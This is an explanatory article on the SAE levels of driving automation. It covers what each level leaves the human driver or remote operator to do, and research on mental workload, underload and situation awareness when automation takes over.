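# Levels of driving automation and the demands they place on the human operator

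## What each level of automation leaves the human to do

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle on a sustained basis. Engineers and regulators grade it from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where a system can drive wherever a person reasonably could. SAE International, an association of aerospace and automotive engineers, defines these levels in a standard usually called J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

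Each level of automation leaves the person a different job. At one level, the driver steers and brakes. At another, the car steers and brakes while the driver checks that it does both properly. At a third, the driver may read until the car signals them to take over. Some vehicles have no driver, and a person in a remote centre helps when the vehicle gets stuck.

In 2013 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a set of automation levels in a study of their legal consequences. SAE International largely adopted those levels when it issued J3016 in January 2014, and added supporting definitions and a sixth level, full automation. The standard began as a vocabulary for engineers. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how later editions added the roles of the humans involved, and then fleet operations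 and remote assistance centres. SAE wrote the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text.

### The driving task and its parts

SAE International calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. Its three main parts are steering, speed control, and detecting and responding to objects and events. Detecting and responding involves noticing something on the road, recognising what it is, preparing a response, and carrying it out. The task also includes planning manoeuvres and signalling to others with lights or horn, but not choosing a destination or departure time.

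A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of traffic, is also at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to the vehicle ahead, is at Level 1.

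Almost every feature works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its maker designed it. One of SAE's examples is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled motorways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. Makers of Level 3 and Level 4 features must build them to monitor these limits and operate only within them. SAE does not require this at Levels 1 and 2, where the driver has to judge whether the road suits the feature.

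The remaining task is the fallback, the response needed when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain. A person or the system must then either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot safely continue. The vehicle might stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on or, less safely, in its lane. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may drive well in a traffic jam but be unable to get itself to safety when a sensor fails.

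### The six levels

The table sets out who does each part while the automation is on.

| Level | Steering and speed control | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | What the human may stop doing | What the human must still be ready for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Human | Human | Human | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human; system handles some events | Human | Either steering or speed control | Taking back the whole task at once, with or without a warning |
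| 2: Partial automation | System | Human; system handles some events | Human | Steering and speed control, but not watching | Taking back the whole task at once, with or without a warning |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Human | Watching the road and the system | A takeover request, or an obvious vehicle fault such as a burst tyre |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | All driving, and standing by to drive | Nothing for safety's sake; perhaps driving on after the domain ends |
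| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | All driving, on any road a typical driver could manage | Nothing |

Going from Level 1 to Level 2 relieves the driver of the remaining steering or speed control but changes little else. SAE International lists nearly the same duties for both levels: do whatever part of the driving the system does not, supervise the system, decide when to switch it on and off, and take over immediately when necessary.

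The human's role first changes substantially at Level 3, where they may stop watching. The person in the driver's seat becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user, who must be qualified to drive and able to notice a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in SAE's terms). SAE calls this state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, using the example of a person who hears a telephone ring without having watched it. The user should also respond, even without a request, to a fault that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car to one side. They aren't expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror.

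After a takeover request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. SAE doesn't specify a more exact time, but the UN rules on takeover requests give firmer figures. The person then either drives on or decides that the vehicle has to stop.

At Level 4 the human is a passenger and no longer the fallback. The system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever necessary. A car with a Level 4 motorway feature may still prompt the passenger to drive as the exit approaches, but if the passenger is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The system may also delay returning control when the passenger requests it, for example in the middle of a tight curve. A Level 3 system must return control immediately on request, because its user may have felt a fault that the system has not detected.

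Some Level 3 systems can sometimes stop safely on their own. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in an interview with SAE International's editors that this does not make them Level 4, because a system that can pull onto a shoulder cannot do so on a bridge without one. If the design needs a person in even some situations, that person has to stay ready whenever the system is driving.

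### One stationary car, four levels

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway and another car has broken down in its lane, some way ahead.

With Level 1 adaptive cruise control, the driver steers and the system manages the speed. The system may brake for a stationary car ahead or fail to recognise it, and the driver is responsible for reacting in either case.

At Level 2 the car also steers, but the driver must still react to events on the road. The system can handle only some of them, and it may not signal when it misses one. SAE International does not count a miss as a system failure if it is a brief lapse caused by the design's inherent limits. Wendling places General Motors' Super Cruise at Level 2, even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, because, as she told SAE International, it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. A camera checks the driver's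 face, and the feature switches itself off if the driver does not pay enough attention.

At Level 3, the system has to detect the stationary car and brake or steer around it, while the person in the driver's seat may be reading. According to Wendling, a Level 3 vehicle must manage all safety-critical and time-critical situations itself and hand over only afterwards, a principle that Germany has written into law. If the system cannot handle the scene, for example because a crash blocks the road and traffic has to go around it, it issues a takeover request and the person drives past the obstruction. If the person does not respond, some vehicles will stop in their lane as a last resort, but SAE regards this as a separate safety net and does not require it for Level 3.

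At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to do anything about the stationary car. The system must drive past it or, if it cannot, find a safe place to stop.

### What a level does not measure

A level describes the design of a feature and the role that design gives the human. It applies to the feature, not the vehicle, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and Level 4 valet parking, and be at Level 0 when all of them are off.

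The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International states that no test or set of tests could conclusively verify it, because the level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature and its user to do. Poor performance does not change it. A robotaxi prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, however often the driver has to take over. The level therefore describes how the work of driving is divided between the system and the human, not how well the system drives.

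A person's role at each level is defined by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who falls asleep during Level 3 driving is still the fallback-ready user, and a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver. The classification doesn't show whether people can do what the design expects, which has to be studied through experiments and crash investigations.

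### The look of a ladder

The main criticism of the scale is that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 implies that higher levels are more advanced and safer. Many people read them that way. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026), a news-agency explainer for general readers, states that the higher the level, the more advanced the automation. Car makers have treated the numbers as a score. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes how Chinese brands competed for years with claims of "L2.5" and "L2.9", which nobody had to verify, and predicts that a mandatory national standard will end the practice.

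SAE International treats the levels as names, not ranks, that imply nothing about merit, sophistication or order of deployment. It also rules out fractional levels because they blur who is responsible for what. There is a good technical argument against ranking the levels. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because hardly anything can get in their way, whereas a Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, likewise told the Pforzheimer Zeitung that Levels 3 and 4 are about equally demanding and differ mainly in purpose.

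In her SAE International interview, Wendling said that "J3016 is a convention" and could have been different, but she defended it as comprehensive and coherent. Without it, she said, critics would lack the vocabulary for their objections. She added that it is an engineering standard and not really aimed at the public, for whom SAE publishes a simplified chart.

The reply is convincing about the technology but less so about the numbering. Each step from Level 1 to Level 4 gives the system more of the work, and SAE's own history of the standard lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the German scheme. The levels are therefore ordered by how much they leave to the human, not by safety. A Level 2 car with an attentive driver could well be safer than a Level 3 car whose user responds badly to a takeover request, and only evidence about people and crashes can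 show whether this is usually the case.

The scale has spread beyond engineers to Germany's vehicle authority and to advertisements. Wendling conceded that her team had tried to draw the levels for the public and had found no correct way to depict detecting and responding to events. This is a problem because that part of the task determines whether the driver must watch the road.

### Driving and assisting from a distance

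The 2021 edition also defines two jobs for people who are not in the driver's seat. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of the dynamic driving task or the fallback in real time, by steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, but the automated system still does the driving. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle that it may proceed.

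SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it for both remote driving and remote assistance. SAE also defines remote driving more broadly than most, including someone who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob, even if they are sitting in the back seat. Other bodies use the term only for a person outside the vehicle, which is its ordinary meaning.

Whether a remote human drives the vehicle or only instructs it can decide its level. Wendling gave SAE International the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. She said the vehicle is at Level 3 if a person in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and at Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. The standard seems a little more lenient, since one of its examples is a Level 4 delivery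 vehicle that parks itself after a failure and is then driven home by a remote driver. The level appears to depend on whether the vehicle needs the remote human's help to reach safety. If it does, that human is a fallback-ready user like the one in a Level 3 car, but connected to the vehicle by a wireless link.

In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing remote driving from remote assistance by where the person's input enters the vehicle's chain of processing. The person is driving remotely if the input goes straight to the controllers or to the steering, throttle and brakes, and assisting remotely if it only helps the system perceive or plan. Equipment is a poor guide to the difference, because an operator who turns a steering wheel is still giving remote assistance if the vehicle uses the movement only as a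 hint and not as a command.

According to Shi and colleagues, German law allows both remote assistance and remote driving. Since 2021, a Level 4 vehicle on public roads must have a "technical supervisor" to assist it remotely. The supervisor may approve or suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle can still refuse if it would endanger someone. Remote driving became legal on public roads in December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years.

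### The standard and the systems in late 2026

A new edition of the standard is in preparation, but the 2021 definitions still apply. iTeh's catalogue lists the ISO version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as "to be revised", dated October 2025. The successor project opened in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's listing of the same title.

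By far the most common role for a driver using automation on the road is to supervise it. Stiller told the Pforzheimer Zeitung that practically every car maker in the world sells Level 2 features. The newest ones allow hands-free driving, but the driver must still pay attention throughout. BMW offers hands-free driving on selected motorways, and Mercedes-Benz is introducing it in stages from the end of 2026 in Germany and the United States, at up to 130 km/h on German motorways.

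Level 3 has lost ground in Germany. Mercedes-Benz offered it in the S-Class and the electric EQS, but the revised S-Class comes without it. BMW stopped offering its version in the 7 Series, probably because too few buyers wanted a system that worked only at low speeds. China, by contrast, gave its first conditional approvals for Level 3 vehicles in December 2025 and is working on a second batch (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). It has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). The car maker BYD now has a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026), far above the traffic-jam speeds of the early German systems.

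Most Level 4 vehicles are robotaxis in large cities. Only a few American and Chinese companies run them, including Google's sister company Waymo. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over. Level 5 remains hypothetical.

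## How mental workload changes with the level

A driver at Level 2 has handed over steering and speed control but still has to watch the road. Two large reviews seem to contradict each other on whether this reduces mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, found that self-rated workload fell by almost half when the car both steered and controlled its speed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, found no significant difference in workload between manual driving and Level 2. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers measure workload.

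### How researchers measure workload

Researchers infer mental workload from what people report, how well they do a second task, and how their bodies react, because workload cannot be observed directly.

The most common measure of mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a drive. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they performed. Researchers often use the unweighted average of the six as the overall score, as Young and Stanton (2004) did in *Taking the load off*, which reports two experiments on adaptive cruise control. Scores below are percentages, where 0 is the lowest possible workload and 100 the highest.

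The detection response task measures how much mental capacity a driver has left over from driving. Every three to five seconds a light comes on, a tone sounds or a small device vibrates against the skin, and the driver presses a button. Researchers record the reaction time and the share of signals answered, according to the Technical University of Munich's guide *Detection Response Task (DRT)*. They usually interpret a slow response as a sign of high workload, assuming that drivers give the signals only the capacity that driving doesn't need.

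A slow response to a detection task does not always indicate high workload, because people also respond slowly when they have too little to do and become bored or sleepy. In a 2003 simulator experiment described by de Winter and colleagues, 25 drivers pressed a switch whenever a red lamp lit up. They took 1.06 seconds on average when driving manually and 1.73 seconds when the car drove itself. Many complained of drowsiness, which probably explains the delay better than overload does. The detection task also adds to workload. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (2021) found in *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load* that it widened people's pupils about as much as a demanding memory exercise did.

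Heart, skin and eye measures have the advantage of being recorded throughout the drive. As workload rises, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, the skin conducts electricity better, and the pupils widen. But these measures also respond to other things, such as physical movement and stress. Heart rate also falls as people get used to an experiment, which can be mistaken for an effect of automation. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues, average heart rate was 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving, 78.0 with adaptive cruise control and 75.6 when the car also steered, but every participant drove manually first and with full automation last. De Winter and colleagues call the heart-rate evidence "rather frail" for reasons like this.

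The measures can disagree even within a single experiment. Stapel and colleagues tested drivers in a Tesla on public roads in 2019. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, drivers who already knew the system rated their workload lower when it was on, reactions in the detection task were slower, and heart rate did not change. These results could indicate lower, higher and unchanged workload, respectively. The three methods probably disagree because they measure different things. The questionnaire includes physical effort and frustration, the detection task depends on alertness as well as spare capacity, and heart rate responds to exertion and stress.

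### The early picture

De Winter and colleagues pooled 37 studies with 1,049 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1, and with "highly automated driving", their term for any system that controlled both steering and speed. The term does not mean Level 4, and it covered both cars that the driver had to supervise and cars that let the driver look away.

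In the 32 studies that used questionnaires, average self-rated workload was 43.5% in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% in highly automated driving. Of the studies that made a comparison with manual driving, all 15 on highly automated driving and 22 of the 24 on adaptive cruise control found lower workload with the automation.

In a second group of 12 studies, some of which were also in the first group, drivers did a self-paced task on a display in the car, such as comparing figures. For every 100 tasks they completed in manual driving, drivers completed 112 with adaptive cruise control and 261 in highly automated driving.

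The 261% figure probably reflects drivers' freedom to look away from the road more than an increase in their spare mental capacity. Drivers have to look at the display to do the task, but while steering they also have to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds or so. Once the car steers, they can look at the display for much longer. Tasks that needed only listening and thinking, such as mental arithmetic or a game of twenty questions, showed no significant difference between manual and automated driving, although there were few such studies.

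Adaptive cruise control does little to reduce mental workload when traffic is steady. In each of Young and Stanton's 2004 experiments, 12 drivers followed another car in a simulator while solving display tasks, which measured their spare mental capacity. When the lead car kept a constant speed on a straight road, adaptive cruise control raised the number of tasks solved from 129 to 137. When the lead car's speed varied on a road with bends, the number rose from 125 to 147. Experienced drivers apparently keep a steady gap with little thought, so automating this helps them little until traffic becomes uneven. Steering demands more mental effort than controlling speed. In a later experiment by the same researchers, with 114 participants, drivers solved 143 display tasks when the car only steered, compared with 85 when it only controlled its speed.

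### Level 2 on its own

Vasta and Biondi reviewed only studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving and were published between January 2010 and May 2024. They excluded studies that gave drivers an extra task in one condition but not the other, since that would bias the comparison. This left 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

Each difference is expressed in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores normally vary, so that different measures can be combined. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number in the table means more workload, more looking away or more non-driving tasks at Level 2.

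| Outcome | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) | No significant difference |
| Workload, reaction tasks and similar | −0.13 (−0.24 to −0.02) | Slightly higher at Level 2 |
| Workload, heart, skin, eye and brain measures | −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.12) | No significant difference |
| Workload, self-ratings | 0.23 (−0.04 to 0.49) | Higher in manual driving, but not significantly |
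| Looking away from the road | −0.51 (−0.73 to −0.29) | More at Level 2 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | −0.28 (−0.51 to −0.05) | More at Level 2 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators only | −0.76 (−1.03 to −0.48) | Much more at Level 2 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads only | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.07) | No significant difference |

The overall workload result comes from 47 comparisons in 26 groups of drivers, and its interval rules out even a small average difference of 0.2. Age, the share of women, and the study setting (road or simulator) made no significant difference, but the type of measure did. This somewhat weakens the overall result, because self-ratings and reaction tasks tend to show opposite effects, and their average will be near zero whatever the reason they disagree.

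The reaction-task result is particularly hard to interpret. Only two of the eight studies behind it individually found a significant effect, and Vasta and Biondi warn that slow responses may come from low workload. In that case, the negative sign is misleading and the reaction tasks may agree with the self-ratings. The workload studies also show signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had probably published too few results showing no difference. The reviewers take this as another reason to doubt that the difference is real.

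Drivers' ratings of their own workload depended on whether they had an extra task. In the five studies that gave them one during both manual and Level 2 driving, they rated manual driving as clearly harder, with an effect of 0.58. In the 12 studies without an extra task, the effect was only 0.06. Drivers seem to notice the relief from steering mainly when they have another task.

The evidence on where drivers look is firmer. At Level 2, drivers looked more at the instrument panel (−0.66) and other places off the road (−0.40), and less at the road and mirrors (−0.62). The pattern held both on real roads and in simulators, with no sign of publication bias. It was somewhat stronger in samples with fewer women. Its size varied widely between studies, and the analysis only partly explained why.

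The finding on non-driving tasks, such as texting or using the radio, is much weaker. It rests largely on three groups of simulator drivers, and it too shows signs of publication bias. The seven groups on real roads showed no significant increase in these tasks, but in most of the road studies researchers monitored the drivers or restricted phone use, which may have discouraged drivers from doing other things.

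### How both reviews can be right

The two reviews measured different things. The 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues relied on questionnaires and on a display task that rewards drivers for taking their eyes off the road. The 2025 review by Vasta and Biondi gave a large share of the total to physiological measures and reaction tasks, which show little or no reduction in workload. Vasta and Biondi attribute part of the difference in results to the earlier review's use of self-ratings alone, but this is not quite accurate, since that review also pooled the display tasks.

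Reviews of driver workload also differ in which levels of automation they cover. A 2017 simulator study by Large and colleagues compared partial automation (Level 2) with high automation in one experiment with 30 participants. *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists the study's scores on the NASA workload questionnaire as 36% for partial automation and 21% for high automation. A review that mixes the two levels will find a larger drop in workload than one that looks only at Level 2.

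Monitoring the automation takes effort. A Level 2 driver has to follow the traffic, keep track of what the system is doing, and judge whether it is about to make a mistake. Banks and Stanton tested a prototype on real roads in 2016 with 32 drivers, who rated their workload higher with the automation on than in manual driving. Mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration all went up. The median workload score was 42%, close to the average for manual driving in a 2014 review. However, these drivers had used the system for only nine minutes, and it kept suggesting when to overtake, so some of the workload may have come from learning an awkward new system.

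Practice seems to reduce workload. Heikoop and colleagues had nine people drive a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for 64 minutes on British motorways. Their average workload score was 19%, and both their ratings and their heart rates fell over time. The experiment had no manual drive for comparison. The participants were car-company employees with extra driver training, and a professional safety driver sat beside them, so their score is probably lower than an ordinary new owner's would be.

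Stapel's Tesla study gives a better idea of how much experience and road conditions matter. Drivers who knew the system had average workload scores of 10% on a nearly empty motorway and 24% on a busy city ring road, while newcomers averaged 25% and 43%. These figures are rough because each group had only seven or eight people, but the level of automation alone is a poor guide to how hard a driver is working. Average scores differed by 14 to 19 points between roads and between experience groups, not much less than the 21-point difference between manual and highly automated driving in the 2014 review.

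At Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road, so mental workload should drop substantially. But Vasta and Biondi found only one road experiment that compared Level 3 with manual driving, so the evidence for a large drop still comes mainly from simulators.

### Too little to do

Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, argued that underload, meaning too little mental demand, is at least as serious a problem as overload. This is puzzling if a person's mental capacity is fixed, because a driver who uses less of it should have more in reserve and cope better when something goes wrong.

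Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, proposed that a driver's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has 100 units of capacity, manual driving takes 60, and an emergency takes 80. Someone driving manually can handle the emergency. If an hour of automated driving with almost nothing to do has shrunk the driver's capacity to 50, the same emergency is too much.

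Researchers used a driving simulator to test the theory that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. They compared manual driving, automated speed control, automated steering, and both forms of automation together. Drivers also did a visual task on the screen to measure their spare attention, while the researchers recorded their eye movements. The researchers divided the number of correct answers by the time spent looking at the task to estimate how much drivers achieved per second of attention. Some forms of automation clearly reduced workload, and estimated capacity fell too, as the theory predicts.

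The researchers told drivers to do the visual task only when they felt they had time, and someone with plenty of time has no reason to hurry. Fewer correct answers per second could therefore mean either a smaller capacity or a more relaxed pace, and it is hard to tell from the experiment which.

Some evidence from brain recordings fits the theory better. In two studies that Vasta and Biondi include, drivers heard a series of identical tones with an occasional odd one, and their brains responded more weakly to the odd tone at Level 2 than in manual driving. In one of the studies, the 20 drivers, who were in a simulator, also rated Level 2 as less mentally demanding. If people's capacity for attention is fixed, an easier task should have left more of it for the tones. But the recordings do not show where the attention went. The drivers may have been absorbed in watching the system, or thinking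 about something else.

The early crash evidence is less persuasive. In an experiment that Young and Stanton cite in their 1997 paper, adaptive cruise control failed to detect that the car ahead was braking, and a third of the drivers hit it. The experiment had only 12 drivers, and each drove for two minutes, which is hardly long enough for attention to decline. They are at least as likely to have crashed because they expected the system to brake. Nilsson reached that conclusion about a similar experiment in 1995, in which four of ten drivers using adaptive cruise control hit a stationary queue, compared with one of ten driving manually.

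The main rival explanation is that capacity stays the same and people use the spare part for something else. Vasta and Biondi favour a version called self-regulation, in which people prefer a moderate level of mental activity. A driver in heavy traffic therefore turns off the radio, and a driver bored by supervising a car looks around for something more interesting. This would explain both of their main results, that drivers at Level 2 look away more and that their total workload stays about the same.

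The activities drivers choose are good evidence that automation frees mental capacity. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues, drivers watched a DVD for 32.5% of the time when the car steered and controlled its speed, and for 2.6% when they drove manually. Drivers can also use the spare capacity for something useful. Drivers in a military convoy who were asked to look out for objects spotted 47% of them with automation and 39% without. This is some evidence against the idea that automation shrinks attention, at least for people who have a reason to stay alert.

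However, self-regulation does not always work. On a Japanese test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, though the researchers had warned them that its steering might fail. The length of the drive probably matters. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, reactions at Level 2 became slower than in manual driving after 40 minutes, and two other studies also found that reactions slowed more quickly at Level 2. Another two found signs that workload fell as the drive went on, so the pattern is far from settled.

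On balance, the self-regulation account explains more of the evidence, particularly for short drives, though long, dull drives do seem to cause some loss of alertness whether or not capacity shrinks. If capacity does shrink, designers should give drivers more to do, even if that makes the drive less comfortable, but if drivers are only using their capacity for other things, drawing their attention back to the road may be enough. Long idle periods are also a concern for people who supervise driverless vehicles from a remote centre.

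### When control returns

Workload can jump when the driver has to take over, whatever it was while the car was driving. Young and Stanton described this in 1997 as the paradox of automation, meaning that automation lowers demand when things are going well and raises it in a crisis. When the automation fails, the driver has to find out what the system is doing, work out what has gone wrong and act on it, all at once. A manual driver in the same traffic is already steering and knows most of this.

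Questionnaires are poor at detecting a brief peak in workload because people fill them in afterwards and give one score for the whole drive. In a 2017 Tesla study that Heikoop and colleagues cite, 12 test drivers each took back control about 12 times in 20 minutes but rated their workload at only 19% on average. Those were routine handovers by experienced people, and any brief peaks would not have shown up in the average.

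Heart rate can change as events happen, but it does not always rise in an emergency. In a 1999 simulator study by De Waard and colleagues, another car cut in just ahead of the participant's automated car. Average heart rate fell slightly, from 73.4 beats a minute to a low of 71.9, and 10 of the 20 drivers never pressed the brake. The absence of a rise in heart rate evidently does not mean that a driver has the situation under control.

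Mental workload should jump less at Level 2 than at Level 3 when the driver takes over, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to have been watching the road. A Level 3 driver who has been reading must work out where the other vehicles are before deciding what to do.

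## Situation awareness and the cost of being out of the loop

Drivers who have to take over from automation start with what they already know about the traffic around them, which researchers call situation awareness. The most widely used account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A person is out of the loop when they have stopped following a task that automation is doing, and so respond slowly or wrongly when the automation fails.

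### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

Suppose a driver is following a van, and another car is waiting in a side road ahead. Perceiving means noticing the car and seeing it start to move. Understanding means realising that it is about to pull out in front of the van. Predicting means expecting the van to brake hard, which lets the driver slow down before its brake lights come on.

Drivers have to see a car before they can predict what it will do, but they may still not understand the situation once they have seen it. Someone who has just looked up from a phone may see two vehicles clearly without having had time to work out that one is about to get in the other's way.

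Merat and Jamson (2009) point out in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* that when the car does some of the driving, the driver also needs to know what the system can cope with. A driver who correctly expects a van ahead to brake may still do nothing because they wrongly believe the system can brake just as hard.

### How researchers measure awareness

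The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. A researcher might ask what is behind the car, whether the vehicle ahead is getting closer, and which vehicle will reach the junction first, then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, is the best known. The method interrupts the drive and is hardly practical on a public road. Some researchers also object that skilled people know where to find information instead of keeping it all in their heads, so these researchers leave the displays visible while they ask questions.

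Eye trackers record where drivers look without interrupting them. A driver who has not checked a mirror for a minute can't know what is in it now, but looking at something does not guarantee taking it in. Drivers look away from the road more at Level 2, so they have fewer chances to notice a hazard, but gaze data don't show how well they understand the hazards they do notice.

Researchers can also stage a sudden event and time the driver's response. Response time is the measure closest to what matters for safety, but it depends on more than awareness. A driver who responds slowly may have understood the danger but expected the car to deal with it, or may have needed a moment to get a foot back to the pedal.

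### How automation erodes awareness

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* long before cars could steer themselves, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This takes away the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts harder.

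One reason is that people check less. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm is broken. The half-hour figure may not apply to driving, because a road offers more to look at than a steady dial. But she also observed that people stop monitoring a system properly when it has worked well for a long time, and this carries over easily to driving.

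People who only watch also process information differently. According to Bainbridge, an operator who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This mental picture of the plant takes time to build, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Drivers build a similar picture as they drive. For example, deciding whether to overtake forces them to judge the gap and the speed of the car behind. A driver who watches the car make the same decision doesn't have to make those judgments.

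Automation also reduces the feedback drivers get from the controls. Drivers who are steering can feel a crosswind or a soft tyre through the wheel. If the system corrects for the pull, the car keeps straight and the driver feels nothing until they take over. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

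Poor feedback about the automation's settings can be just as dangerous. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, cite an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

Physical skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has to take over needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may require the most training, since their operators get so little practice at taking over.

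Bainbridge did not think training could solve every case. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, she argued, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Many emergencies on the road develop that quickly. Her reasoning supports SAE International's requirement that a Level 3 system keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request, and it makes Level 2, where the driver may get no warning, look harder to defend.

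In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the loss of awareness experimentally. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes choices in a specialised field. The researchers varied how much of the deciding the program did, and then made it fail. People who had worked with more automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after it failed. Those who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness.

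Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of lower situation awareness under automation. Participants had no other task to distract them, which supports this conclusion. Their self-rated workload also did not differ significantly between levels of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation. However, the participants were students who made route decisions and did not steer a car.

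### Late braking in a simulator

Merat and Jamson looked for the same effect in driving. In the University of Leeds simulator, 39 people drove two nearly identical stretches of urban road, each about 18 km long. They drove one manually. On the other, the car steered, kept to 40 mph and stayed two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The researchers told participants to oversee the driving at all times on both stretches. Merat and Jamson called the system "highly automated", but the human's job was essentially that of a Level 2 driver.

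Three times on each stretch, the car in front braked hard at a junction. The cause was always visible about three seconds earlier: a car pulled out of a side road, traffic lights changed, or an oncoming car turned across the traffic. A driver who was following events could therefore start braking before the lead car did. The automation could brake at no more than 0.25 g, well under half the lead car's deceleration, and an alarm sounded when that was not enough.

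| Average across the events | Manual driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Braking after the lead car's brake lights came on | 0.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.82 s | 1.44 s |
| Shortest time gap to the lead car | 2.54 s | 1.60 s |

At 40 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds, although here the automation was already slowing it a little. The timing of braking also depended on the event. With the automation on, nearly all the drivers braked only after the alarm when a car pulled out of the side road, but only 20 of the 39 did so at the traffic lights, which were easier to see coming.

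The delay is large and clear, but it is weaker evidence about drivers' awareness. Merat and Jamson acknowledge that drivers may have seen the danger and trusted the car to handle it. The researchers had also promised them an alarm if the system could not cope, so they had some reason to wait for it. Drivers in the automated condition also had their feet off the accelerator and their hands off the wheel, which probably slowed their response somewhat. Freezing the simulation just before the lead car braked would have helped distinguish drivers who had missed the danger from those who were relying on the system.

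### The trade-off between good days and bad days

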